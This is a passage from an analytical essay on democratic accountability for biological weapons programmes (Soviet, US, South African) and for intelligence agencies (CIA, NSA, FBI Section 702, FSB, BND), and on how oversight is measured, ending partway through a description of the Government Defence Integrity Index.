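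Leitenberg dates the Soviet expansion to the end of 1971, when the Communist Party's Central Committee, under Leonid Brezhnev, approved it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision between 1969 and 1971 and attributes it to the top of the party and the armed forces' General Staff. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that the state created for the purpose. Together with the ministries of defence, health and agriculture, it ran 40 to 50 facilities. Its scientists were supposed to use genetic engineering, then a new technique, to create pathogens better suited to war than natural ones. According to Leitenberg, the stockpiles still held only unmodified strains in 1990.

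Very few people knew the whole Soviet plan. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions. Most of what historians know comes from these managers and their scientists. Much less is known about the military side, which Zilinskas considers larger and more important. Leitenberg holds a small group responsible for keeping the programme going: some senior members of the Academy of Sciences, a directorate of the General Staff, and officials who supervised the arms industry. Soviet biology had fallen badly behind, and Zilinskas argues that biologists appealed to military needs to get the state to fund genetic engineering.

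American deception may have encouraged the Soviet programme. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence since 1965. After the president announced in November 1969 that the United States was ending its biological weapons programme, they used a double agent to claim that it was secretly continuing. The president's National Security Council and the CIA did not learn of this until early 1971, over a year later, and the operation stopped by the middle of that year. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their joint history, thought the false stories might have led the Soviet Union to expand its anthrax programme massively. Two years later Leitenberg wrote that, judging from his interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, the deception had not affected the decision to violate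 the treaty. Both views could be right, since the stories could have enlarged one part of the programme without causing the violation.

Outsiders first learned much about the Soviet programme in October 1989, when the director of one of its main laboratories defected to Britain. The American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg says that Politburo documents prove Gorbachev knew about the programme, although he repeatedly denied that it existed. His generals also habitually lied to him about it, so the programme was poorly accountable even to the country's ruler, which is the kind of accountability a dictatorship is expected to have.

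Boris Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet programme in 1992, under American pressure, and ordered it to stop. He promised to dismiss the officers who had run it, but they kept their posts. Russia agreed that September to open its military laboratories to visitors, then dragged out the talks on how to do so until they collapsed in 1996. Western aid programmes got access to the former Biopreparat sites, where they found legitimate civilian work. Three military laboratories were still closed to visitors when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, and he could not say whether the programme had ever completely ended. Zilinskas adds that since Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials have gone back to claiming that the programme was purely defensive.

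### The Sverdlovsk outbreak of 1979

The Soviet government long concealed the worst known accident of its biological weapons programme, even though it happened in the middle of a city. In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not tell even the local health authorities what they were dealing with, although doing so might have saved lives. Officials blamed contaminated meat and put up posters warning people against it, and inspectors at roadblocks burned the meat they found. The KGB confiscated the hospital records.

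Reports reached the Western press in early 1980. According to the National Security Archive, US intelligence went back to its satellite images and intercepts from the previous spring and found inconclusive signs of a serious accident: roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. In 1988 two Soviet physicians came to the United States and presented the meat story in detail, with 96 cases and 64 deaths. Meselson, who had been asking for an independent investigation, was among the scientists who found it plausible but wanted more evidence.

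He got his chance after the Soviet Union collapsed. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, report how they reconstructed the epidemic without the official records:

- They started with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had drawn up from KGB files to compensate families. They compared it with gravestones, hospital lists and notes on 42 autopsies that local pathologists had carried out. This gave them 66 people who had died of anthrax and 11 who had survived. They thought that the government's list covered most or all of the deaths.
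- They interviewed survivors and relatives to find out where the patients had lived and worked. Of the 66 patients for whom they had both addresses, 60 worked, lived or attended army reserve classes in a strip about 4 kilometres long, which began at Compound 19.
- They found records of animals that had died of anthrax in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.
- They checked weather data from the airport. Some of the victims were reservists who had been in the area only during the day, starting on Monday, April 2. Between then and the first illnesses, the wind blew along the strip only on that Monday.

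Contaminated meat could hardly have produced this pattern. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the anthrax had escaped into the air from the compound during the day on April 2. They could not establish what the staff had been working on or why the anthrax escaped. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former second-in-command at Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter. However, he belonged to the civilian side of the programme, and this was a military laboratory.

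The government conceded nothing for thirteen years. In May 1992 Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief during the outbreak, said the KGB had admitted that military work was the cause. Families received compensation, but the state is not known to have punished anyone. Within months, the head of Yeltsin's disarmament committee cast doubt on the admission.

### Secret biodefence and the anthrax letters of 2001

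The Biological Weapons Convention allows defensive research, which outsiders can find hard to distinguish from work on a weapon. On September 4, 2001, The New York Times reported that US agencies had been running several secret projects of this kind. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, a Pentagon agency had built a small production plant to see whether terrorists could, and the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a modified pathogen that Russian scientists had described. The government said all of this was defensive, but officials in the Clinton administration had disagreed about whether the bomb broke the treaty. The United States had also left the projects out of the annual declarations that treaty members make to reassure each other. Weeks before the article appeared, it had rejected a draft agreement on inspections.

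These projects show that agencies could take the United States close to the limits of a treaty without the public or other governments knowing. Journalists, rather than an oversight body, revealed this. The projects were tiny compared with Biopreparat, and they do not show that the United States had resumed making weapons.

Two weeks later someone began mailing anthrax. KUNC's *FBI faulted for overstating science in anthrax case* (2011) lists NBC News, the New York Post and the offices of two senators among the targets. The National Academies' *Review of the Scientific Approaches used During the FBI's Investigation* reports that 22 people fell ill and five of them died. Investigators first suspected foreign terrorists, then spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former government scientist who had nothing to do with the letters and later won a settlement of several million dollars.

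The FBI traced the letters to the US Army's own biodefence institute at Fort Detrick. Alice Gast, in her *Opening Statement* (2011) as chair of the National Academies' review, explained that the FBI had collected samples of the same strain from laboratories around the world and connected the letters to one flask at the institute. Bruce Ivins, an army microbiologist, was in charge of that flask. Thomas, Cloherty and Ryan (2011), in *Panel Review Questions FBI Theory in Anthrax Attacks After 9/11*, note that he maintained his innocence until his suicide in 2008. The FBI closed the case in 2010, naming him as the sole attacker.

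The FBI had asked the National Academies to examine its science. The panel found that the bureau had overstated the link between the flask and the letters. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI’s Investigation* (2011), the panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The panel did not assess the FBI's other evidence against Ivins, such as his late nights in the laboratory, so its findings do not clear him. But he never stood trial, so no court has tested the case against him.

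If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history came from inside the country's own defence programme. Checks on who could order an attack would not have stopped him, because he needed no order. Launching a missile requires two officers to turn their keys, but a scientist working alone at night could carry a pathogen out of the building in his pocket.

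### Project Coast

South Africa's programme began under P. W. Botha, who became head of government in 1978. NTI's *South Africa Chemical Overview* traces it to his "total strategy" against threats to the apartheid state. The military gave the work to its chief medical officer, who recruited university scientists with the help of a young army doctor, Wouter Basson. Basson became the project leader, supervised by a committee of a few generals. Front companies ran the laboratories, and the money came from a secret defence account that parliament could barely examine.

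White South Africans could vote a government out, but the Black majority, whose members were the most likely targets, had no vote. According to the foreword of Gould and Folb's *Project Coast*, the regime planned to use chemical and biological agents on people. In selectorate theory, having no vote put most of the country's inhabitants in the same position as foreigners.

President F. W. de Klerk wound the programme down in stages and closed it by early 1993. By then South Africa's border wars were over, and he was negotiating the end of white rule. In December 1992, after an internal inquiry into covert military operations, he dismissed or retired 23 officers. Basson's activities stayed secret until 1997, when police arrested him for selling Ecstasy and found trunks full of the project's documents.

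The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which the new democracy had set up to investigate the crimes of apartheid, held public hearings in June and July 1998. Its *Special Investigation into Project Coast* describes a network of professors, doctors, laboratories and front companies with extensive support from abroad. Witnesses spoke of poisons for killing individual opponents and of research into secretly reducing the fertility of Black women. The commission concluded that Basson had directed almost everything, and it blamed the generals for gross negligence because they had approved large sums for work they did not understand or try to understand. In Bovens's terms, Basson had a forum to answer to, but its members did not ask the questions needed to hold him to account.

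The World Socialist Web Site's *South Africa* (2002), a strongly partisan report, records that a judge cleared Basson of 46 counts of murder, fraud and drug dealing in April 2002, after a six-year investigation and evidence from 153 prosecution witnesses. It accuses the judge of blatant bias, and NTI notes that many other critics of apartheid wanted an appeal before a less partisan judge. In 2013 the medical regulator found Basson guilty of unprofessional conduct, but he fought the sentencing in court for years. South Africans learned a great deal about Project Coast because their country had become a democracy, but Basson, who ran it, never went to prison for it.

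### Democracy, usefulness and outsiders

Democracy did not prevent these programmes, since elected leaders approved them in both the United States and Britain. Nor did it bring the facts out quickly. Americans waited 26 years to learn about the San Francisco test, twice as long as Russians waited for their government to admit what had happened in Sverdlovsk. However, that admission came only after the Soviet state collapsed, whereas in the United States the work of reporters and a Senate subcommittee was enough to reveal the test.

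Military usefulness may explain why governments keep or give up weapons, but this explanation fits the United States and South Africa better than the Soviet Union. Nixon had thousands of nuclear warheads and could give up germ weapons with little loss. The Soviet Union also had a vast nuclear arsenal, yet it expanded its biological weapons programme. According to Leitenberg, those weapons could not have reached the continental United States, apart from Alaska. South Africa's programme ended as the conflicts that had inspired it were ending.

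Scientists with access to the leadership helped turn Washington against biological weapons and Moscow towards them. Meselson had a university post, could publish what he liked and gained nothing from a larger weapons budget. Soviet biologists depended on the state for everything, and proposing a weapon was a good way to get money for their field. None of them could have started a public campaign against the programme. Basson's scientists worked for front companies under military secrecy and were in much the same position.

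Three countries are too few to separate these causes confidently. Strategic calculation probably made it easy for the United States to stop, and democracy probably contributed by allowing a public controversy and independent experts who could use it. This only partly supports the premise about open criticism, because the decision to have a weapons programme was open to debate in 1969 but the tests on cities, the CIA's toxins and the biodefence projects were not. The American record on those activities looks much more like the Soviet and South African records.

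### How the United States oversees risky pathogen research now

Most dangerous research on pathogens today is done in civilian laboratories for medical reasons. Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that can make it more harmful or help it spread, often to predict how it might evolve or to design vaccines. The government controls this work mainly through the funding it provides.

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, that accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight. Two days later, the Congressional Research Service reports, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, stopped accepting applications for such research and announced that it would suspend existing projects. The order called for a full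 replacement policy within 120 days, but the policy took more than fourteen months.

The United States Government (2026) policy, dated July 20, bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research and for life sciences research in "countries of concern". Research that might turn out to be dangerous can go ahead only after several checks:

1. The lead scientist assesses the project and states in writing whether it falls under the policy.
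2. A committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution weighs the risks and benefits with the scientist and draws up a plan to reduce the risks.
3. A single review body for the whole government examines the plan and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
4. The funding agency decides, and the institution's committee then reviews the project at least once a year.

If the work unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared outside the policy.

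On paper, this is far more accountability than Fort Detrick or Biopreparat faced, but nearly all of it stays within the executive branch. The funding agencies set up the "independent" review body, and their annual reports go to White House offices. The review body must publish its recommendations each year, leaving out anything that might compromise national security. Agency heads can also ask for a review within 30 days if they consider a project critical to national security and its benefits greater than its risks. These requests still go to the review body, but the public will learn least about secret biodefence, which outsiders have found hardest to examine in the past.

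The policy does not ban privately funded research, although institutions that take federal money must report it. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such research. The policy also generally exempts purely computational work, including the design of new pathogens, until someone proposes to make the result in a laboratory.

The American Society for Microbiology warned that the broad categories would shut down research the country needs to protect against outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Which research is restricted depends largely on how reviewers interpret phrases such as "significant negative societal consequences". RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) therefore recommends that agencies use objective,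 published criteria. The NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes new safety rules for all research with biological hazards and a stronger role for local biosafety committees. Comments are due by October 19.

Agencies have until October 18, 2026, to set up the review body. The policy gives two different deadlines for their detailed guidance, mid-November and mid-January. The suspension that Trump ordered in May 2025 remains in force until both the guidance and the review body are in place.

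## How far elected governments control their intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies work in secret by design, and the people who oversee them depend on the agencies for much of their information. The United States is the most useful test of whether elected governments can control such agencies, because investigators, courts and leakers have documented so many failures there. Its agencies have not necessarily behaved worse than those of other countries.

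### The Church Committee and COINTELPRO

For almost three decades after creating the CIA in 1947, Congress asked it few questions. A handful of senior members heard informal briefings, and one of them, Senator Leverett Saltonstall, said in 1956 that there were things about the agency he would rather not know. In December 1974, Seymour Hersh of The New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War, although the law gave it no internal security role. The Senate set up a special committee, chaired by Frank Church of Idaho, that got access to the intelligence agencies' files.

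The Church Committee published its final report in 1976. Its investigators had found that:

- The CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had received copies of millions of telegrams from three telegraph companies. The arrangement dated from the 1940s, before the agency itself existed.
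- The CIA had been involved in at least eight plots to kill Fidel Castro. Officials had spoken so vaguely, in order to let presidents deny knowledge, that the committee could not establish who at the top had approved them.
- The FBI had run secret campaigns to disrupt American political groups from 1956 to 1971, under the name COINTELPRO.

Under COINTELPRO, the FBI targeted communists, the Ku Klux Klan, opponents of the Vietnam War and Black civil rights organisations. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, got people dismissed from their jobs and stirred up violence between rival groups. In 1964 the bureau mailed Martin Luther King secret recordings of his private life, with an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. Attorney General Robert Kennedy had approved wiretaps on King the year before, but nobody outside the FBI is known to have approved the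 letter.

COINTELPRO, the FBI's covert campaigns against domestic political groups, came to light through a burglary, not through any oversight body. In March 1971 antiwar activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed the files they found to newspapers. One page carried the word COINTELPRO, and a television reporter, Carl Stern, had to sue to find out what it meant. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, ended the campaigns a few weeks after the burglary and died in office the next year. Nobody went to prison over COINTELPRO. In 1980 a jury convicted two senior FBI officials of authorising later break-ins at the homes of radicals' friends and relatives, but President Reagan pardoned both.

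The evidence gave little support to Church's early suggestion that the CIA might have behaved like a rogue elephant. His committee found that every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Nixon's had allowed or encouraged agencies to handle political intelligence. A parallel House inquiry concluded that the CIA had been "utterly responsive" to the president and his national security adviser. Reformers therefore had to restrain presidents as well as agencies.

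### The system Congress built

Congress responded over the following decades by creating several forums, in Bovens's sense, that could learn secrets on the public's behalf:

- The Senate and the House each set up a permanent intelligence committee, in 1976 and 1977. The agencies must keep these committees informed, though a president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders.
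- The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 created a secret court. To watch someone under the original rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the government generally has to show a judge probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.
- Inspectors general investigate their own agencies and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The CIA got an independent one in 1989.
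- The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examines counterterrorism programmes. It has five seats, and no party may hold more than three. Congress created it in 2004 and made it independent in 2007.

US oversight is weaker because members of Congress who learn a secret cannot tell voters, and because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court normally hears only the government's side. By the end of 2012 the court had approved nearly 34,000 surveillance applications and rejected about a dozen. Its presiding judge said in 2013 that judges often demand changes before approving an application. About a quarter of applications changed substantially over one three-month period.

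### Telephone records

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what people said. From 2006 the FISA court approved the collection under a law that let the government demand business records "relevant" to an investigation. The government argued that all the records were relevant because any of them might reveal a terrorist's contacts.

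The court learned of violations only when the government reported them. The rules allowed analysts to search the records only for phone numbers they had good reason to connect with terrorism. In early 2009 government lawyers admitted that the NSA had been checking incoming records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively". He tightened the conditions for some months, but the collection continued and his opinion stayed secret.

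In 2005 and 2006 newspapers reported on parts of the National Security Agency's (NSA) surveillance of Americans. Senator Ron Wyden knew about the agency's bulk collection of phone records from his seat on the intelligence committee. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden could not contradict him without revealing classified information. Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a court order that proved the answer false.

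The collection had run for nearly twelve years before the public learned of it, and ending it took another two. In January 2014 a majority of the privacy board concluded that the programme had no sound legal basis. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. An appeals court ruled the programme unlawful in May 2015, and Congress banned bulk collection the next month. Clapper apologised for his answer and kept his post until 2017. Prosecutors charged Snowden, who now lives in Russia, but none of the officials.

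### The CIA's detention programme

In 2002 the CIA began holding terrorism suspects in secret prisons abroad. Its interrogators waterboarded some of them and kept others awake for up to 180 hours. The agency briefed a few congressional leaders but did not tell the full intelligence committees until September 2006, after The Washington Post had revealed the prisons to the public in November 2005. The CIA's inspector general criticised the programme in a classified report in 2004, and the agency's director later ordered an inquiry into the inspector general's office.

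The same month, CIA officers destroyed videotapes of interrogations. When The New York Times revealed this two years later, the Senate Intelligence Committee started asking what had been on them, and in 2009 it began a full study. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA documents. In a summary released in December 2014, the committee counted at least 119 prisoners, at least 26 of whom did not meet the CIA's own standard for detention. It concluded that the harsh methods had not been effective at getting information and that the CIA had misled the White House, the Justice Department and Congress. The CIA admitted serious mistakes but denied misleading anyone systematically, and it maintained that prisoners subjected to the methods had provided valuable intelligence. Most Republicans on the committee rejected the conclusions, partly because the staff had not interviewed the officers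 involved.

The committee's staff had to read the documents on computers in a CIA building. In early 2014 CIA employees searched the staff's part of the network to find out how the staff had obtained an internal CIA review that supported some of their findings. The agency's acting general counsel also referred the staff to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. The committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, publicly accused the CIA of searching the staff's computers, which its director, John Brennan, denied. In July the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the staff's files, and Brennan apologised. A review board he appointed recommended no discipline, and the Justice Department charged nobody on either side.

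None of the officials who designed or ran the prisons faced charges either. A federal prosecutor reviewed the treatment of 101 prisoners and closed his last two cases in 2012. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who had talked about waterboarding on television, went to prison for revealing a colleague's identity to a reporter. The Senate confirmed Gina Haspel, who had run one of the prisons, as CIA director in 2018. The programme stopped because of an election. President Obama ended it in January 2009, almost six years before the public could read the Senate's summary.

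### FBI searches of Section 702 data

Oversight worked better, though slowly, in the case of Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008. It allows surveillance without a separate court order for each target:

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write rules for choosing targets and for searching the results.
2. The FISA court reviews the rules and can approve a year of surveillance.
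3. The agencies choose the targets, who must be foreigners outside the United States, and direct American companies to hand over their communications. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office of the director of national intelligence, estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025.
4. The agencies store the messages, including any that targets exchanged with Americans, and can then search them for a particular American's name or email address.

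For years, some members of both parties have wanted to require a warrant for that last step. Stewart Baker, once the NSA's chief lawyer, told Congress in January 2026 that the government should not need separate permission to look at information it already holds, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The dispute is mainly about the FBI, which receives data on only about 3% of the targets but also investigates Americans for crimes.

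According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), Justice Department reviewers began to notice a sharp rise in improper searches in about 2016, many of them by FBI staff who had misunderstood the rules. In 2018 the FISA court held that the FBI's practice violated both Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The FBI changed its systems and training, but significant violations continued in 2020 and 2021. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an online encyclopaedia article, reports more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022. The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans’ data last year* (2026) reports that FBI staff had looked up people involved in the January 6 attack on the Capitol and in the George Floyd protests, as well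 as a member of the House Intelligence Committee.

In 2022, the government published its first yearly count of the FBI's searches for Americans' data. Nextgov's *FBI Ran Over 3 Million Searches on Americans' Electronic Data* (2022) put the 2021 figure at just under 3.4 million. A year later, the FBI began counting each search term only once, however often staff used it, which is closer to how other agencies count. ODNI (2023) gives the figures under both methods.

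| Twelve months to November | Every search | Each search term once |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | just under 3.4 million | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | about 204,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | | 57,094 |
| 2024 | | 5,518 |
| 2025 | | 7,413 |

The new counting method lowers every year's total, but it does not explain the decline. The total fell by about 94% between 2021 and 2022 on the old count, which Fox News (2023) reported, and by about 96% on the new one. The 2021 total was unusually high because analysts ran about 1.9 million searches for possible victims of a single hacking campaign, the Dayton Daily News notes. Even without those searches, the total fell by nearly 90% the following year. The figures don't show how many Americans the FBI looked up, because one person may have several email addresses and phone numbers. The FBI also sometimes runs searches in batches, and if one term in a batch relates to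 an American, it counts every term in the batch.

Most of the improvement seems real. From 2021 the FBI required advance approval for sensitive searches and changed its software to prevent accidental ones. In 2023 it introduced escalating penalties for careless staff. According to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, an official fact sheet, anyone involved in a violation also immediately loses access to the raw data while the FBI reviews the case. No prosecution for an improper search is publicly known. In 2024 Congress wrote many of these rules into law and required the Justice Department to audit every FBI search for an American. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that widespread violations appeared to have stopped, but it had only a year of evidence and would not say that the problem was over. Several officials also worried that staff now avoided searches they ought to run, an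 effect that Bovens would have expected from very strict control.

A secret ruling has since cast doubt on the counts. On March 17, 2026, the FISA court reportedly objected to filters that let analysts narrow results to one American's messages. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* relays press reports that the court considered this a search of that person, and that analysts had used the filters without the approvals and records the law requires. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that such searches escaped the audits and the yearly count. If so, the published totals are too low, and nobody outside the government can tell by how much. The Justice Department is appealing, according to CyberScoop.

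### Inspectors general and the privacy board in 2025

The audits and reviews that brought the FBI's searches under control depend on officials who can safely report bad news. Four days after taking office in January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, though not the Justice Department's. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the eight inspectors who had sued. She reasoned that Trump could give proper notice and dismiss them again.

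That January Trump also removed the privacy board's three Democratic members. One seat was already vacant, so only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained, leaving the board short of the three members it needs for a quorum. Judge Walton, who had criticised the NSA in 2009, ordered the government to reinstate two of the Democrats, but an appeals court suspended his order.

The administration holds that the Constitution lets a president remove officials who exercise executive power. A democratic argument for this is that voters chose the president, not the inspectors. But an inspector is a weak check on a president who can dismiss them for finding wrongdoing.

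The board's staff still produced a study of Section 702, PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). Members had approved the study in December 2024, but no quorum voted on the report. It is largely favourable and reports that 98.5% of FBI searches for Americans between April and November 2024 followed the rules. It also shows that searches involving political, media or religious organisations, or prominent people in them, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The rise may have innocent reasons, but a full board with members from both parties would be best placed to investigate it. The FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies when the inspector general examined it, and the bureau planned to merge it into another division.

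### The expiry of Section 702 in 2026

Congress has one tool that doesn't depend on anyone inside the executive branch, the expiry date. It put one on the surveillance power in Section 702, so the agencies have to ask for the power again every few years. In April 2026, Republicans with privacy concerns helped defeat two longer extensions, and Congress passed two short ones instead. Then the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, resigned, and Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to him, as acting director. Democratic support for renewal collapsed (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The House rejected another short extension by 218 votes to 198, and the law lapsed on June 12.

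Surveillance under Section 702 hardly changed after the law lapsed. The Congressional Research Service explains that existing court orders stay valid until they expire, and the court's latest approval lasts until March 17, 2027. Jay Clayton, who replaced Pulte in July and now also leads the government's AI task force, testified in November that the number of communications collected had not fallen substantially, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found little urgency in Congress a month after the lapse. If Congress does nothing before March, the agencies will generally need an individual court order for each target. But in June two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. By issuing one, the president would claim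 a power that Congress had let expire.

The March ruling is still secret, although the law required the administration to publish it, or a summary, by September 13. In October Wyden and another Democratic senator, Adam Schiff, accused the administration of keeping it secret until Congress renews Section 702. Even so, the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees want to renew Section 702 before the new Congress meets in January. Trump has said he will support renewal only together with his elections bill. As of November 18, negotiators had not settled whether to include the renewal in the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

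### Glennon's double government

In *National Security and Double Government* (2014), the legal scholar Michael Glennon tried to explain why security policy changes so little when governments change. He borrowed an idea from Walter Bagehot, a Victorian journalist who thought that Britain's monarchy and House of Lords impressed the public while the cabinet governed. Glennon argued that Congress, the courts and even the presidency now play a ceremonial role in American security policy, while several hundred officials who manage the security bureaucracy make most of the real decisions. He called these officials Trumanites, after Harry Truman, who signed the law that created the CIA.

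Glennon attributed these officials' power to their position and incentives, not to a conspiracy. They stay for decades and control the secret information that politicians, who come and go, rely on. They risk little by exaggerating a threat, but may be blamed for an attack if they play one down. A politician who overrules them takes the same risk, so most defer, and both sides gain if the public believes that elected leaders decided. Glennon's main evidence was that Obama criticised Bush's policies as a candidate but kept many of them as president, including mass surveillance.

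Section 702 is a more recent example. Homeland Security News Wire notes that Trump and Kash Patel, now the FBI's director, called for major reforms to it during the 2024 campaign. In office, Trump at first asked Congress to extend it for 18 months without changes, according to The Record. The president also depends heavily on the programme. PCLOB reports that in 2025, 63% of the articles in his daily intelligence briefing contained Section 702 information.

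But a new president may see the evidence and agree with his predecessor, or come to like a power once he holds it. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), Jack Goldsmith, who had worked in Bush's Justice Department, argued that courts, Congress, the press and inspectors general had already forced Bush to modify his policies, so Obama inherited versions that the other branches had accepted. The continuity Glennon observed fits all of these explanations.

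Presidents also redirect the agencies when they want to. Bush started the bulk collection of telephone records, and Obama closed the CIA's prisons in his first week. Trump has gone further by removing officials. In 2025 he dismissed the NSA's director, and his defence secretary removed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had doubted Trump's claim that US strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear sites. Tulsi Gabbard, his director of national intelligence, dismissed two leaders of the council that writes joint intelligence assessments after it contradicted the administration's claim that Venezuela's government directed a criminal gang. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. If intelligence officials secretly ran the country, they would probably have prevented these dismissals.

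However, a president with this much control can use the agencies against political opponents, as presidents did before 1976. Analysts who expect to lose their jobs over unwelcome findings will also tell him less. These dangers don't mean the public should count on security officials to resist him. In 2017 Glennon himself warned against relying on them, because officials who can thwart a dangerous president can thwart any other.

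### The KGB and the FSB

The Soviet KGB answered to the leaders of the Communist Party. After Stalin died in 1953, his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, looked likely to take power, so the other leaders had him arrested and shot. They then kept the secret police under close party supervision and could dismiss its chairman. Soviet citizens had no forum in which to question the KGB about the dissidents it sent to labour camps or psychiatric hospitals. Even the Soviet leader could not fully rely on the KGB's obedience. Its chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, helped lead the August 1991 coup against Gorbachev, to whom he reported.

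The FSB, the KGB's main successor inside Russia, answers to the president, who appoints its director. Vladimir Putin was its director in 1998 and 1999. Russian law also gives parliament and the courts a role in overseeing the FSB, but they have little power to act against the president's wishes. In 2006 Alexander Litvinenko, a former FSB officer who had fled to Britain, died in London of radioactive poisoning. A British public inquiry concluded in 2016 that two Russians had killed him, probably on the FSB's orders and with Putin's approval. Russia denied responsibility and refused to extradite the main suspect, Andrei Lugovoi, who won a seat in its parliament in 2007 and later received a state medal.

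American officials have usually escaped punishment too, but Russia has no equivalent of the Senate staff who read the CIA's files, or of the legislature that ended the bulk collection of telephone records.

### Germany and the rights of foreigners

American oversight does little to protect foreigners. Even the warrant that reformers want for Section 702 would apply only to searches for Americans. Germany has gone further, although it too acted only after Snowden's disclosures. In 2014 its parliament opened an inquiry into surveillance. The inquiry found that the foreign intelligence service, the BND, had searched communications for targets that the NSA supplied, including European officials and companies. The government replaced the BND's president in 2016. But it refused to show the inquiry the full list of the NSA's search terms, and the Constitutional Court upheld the refusal, partly because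 disclosure could damage cooperation with the United States.

In May 2020 the same court ruled that Germany's constitution protects foreigners abroad from surveillance by the German state. Foreign journalists and Reporters Without Borders had brought the case. The judges gave parliament until the end of 2021 to rewrite the law. Since 2022 the BND has needed advance approval for many of its surveillance measures from a council that includes six former federal judges and prosecutors. A parliamentary panel elects these six members, and the council reports to that panel in secret.

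## How the accountability of military and intelligence agencies is measured

Germany's new council can block surveillance, but it reports in secret, so outsiders can hardly tell how well it uses its powers. Comparing many countries is even harder. Investigators and historians needed decades to establish what the CIA and the KGB had done, and nobody can repeat that work for every agency every year. Researchers instead use questionnaires about defence ministries, expert ratings of legislatures and courts, and lists of legal powers.

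Anyone who wants to limit a dangerous technology to accountable governments has to say which governments qualify. The existing measures are the obvious place to start, though nobody designed them for this purpose.

### The Government Defence Integrity Index

Transparency International, which campaigns against corruption, compiles the Government Defence Integrity Index (GDI). The 2020 edition covers 77 topics, according to Transparency International, in five areas: politics and policymaking, finance, personnel, military operations and procurement. A country gets its score in four steps:

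1. Researchers who know the country collect documents and conduct interviews.
2. They split each question into narrower indicators. In Transparency International's *GDI Indicators*, the question on legislative scrutiny has one indicator for parliament's formal powers over defence policy, budgets and major arms purchases, and another for whether parliament regularly uses them.
3. They give each indicator 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 by matching the evidence to a written description. Under Transparency International's *2020 GDI Questionnaire* (2019), for example, a defence committee can get full marks for short-term oversight only if it meets at least once a month.
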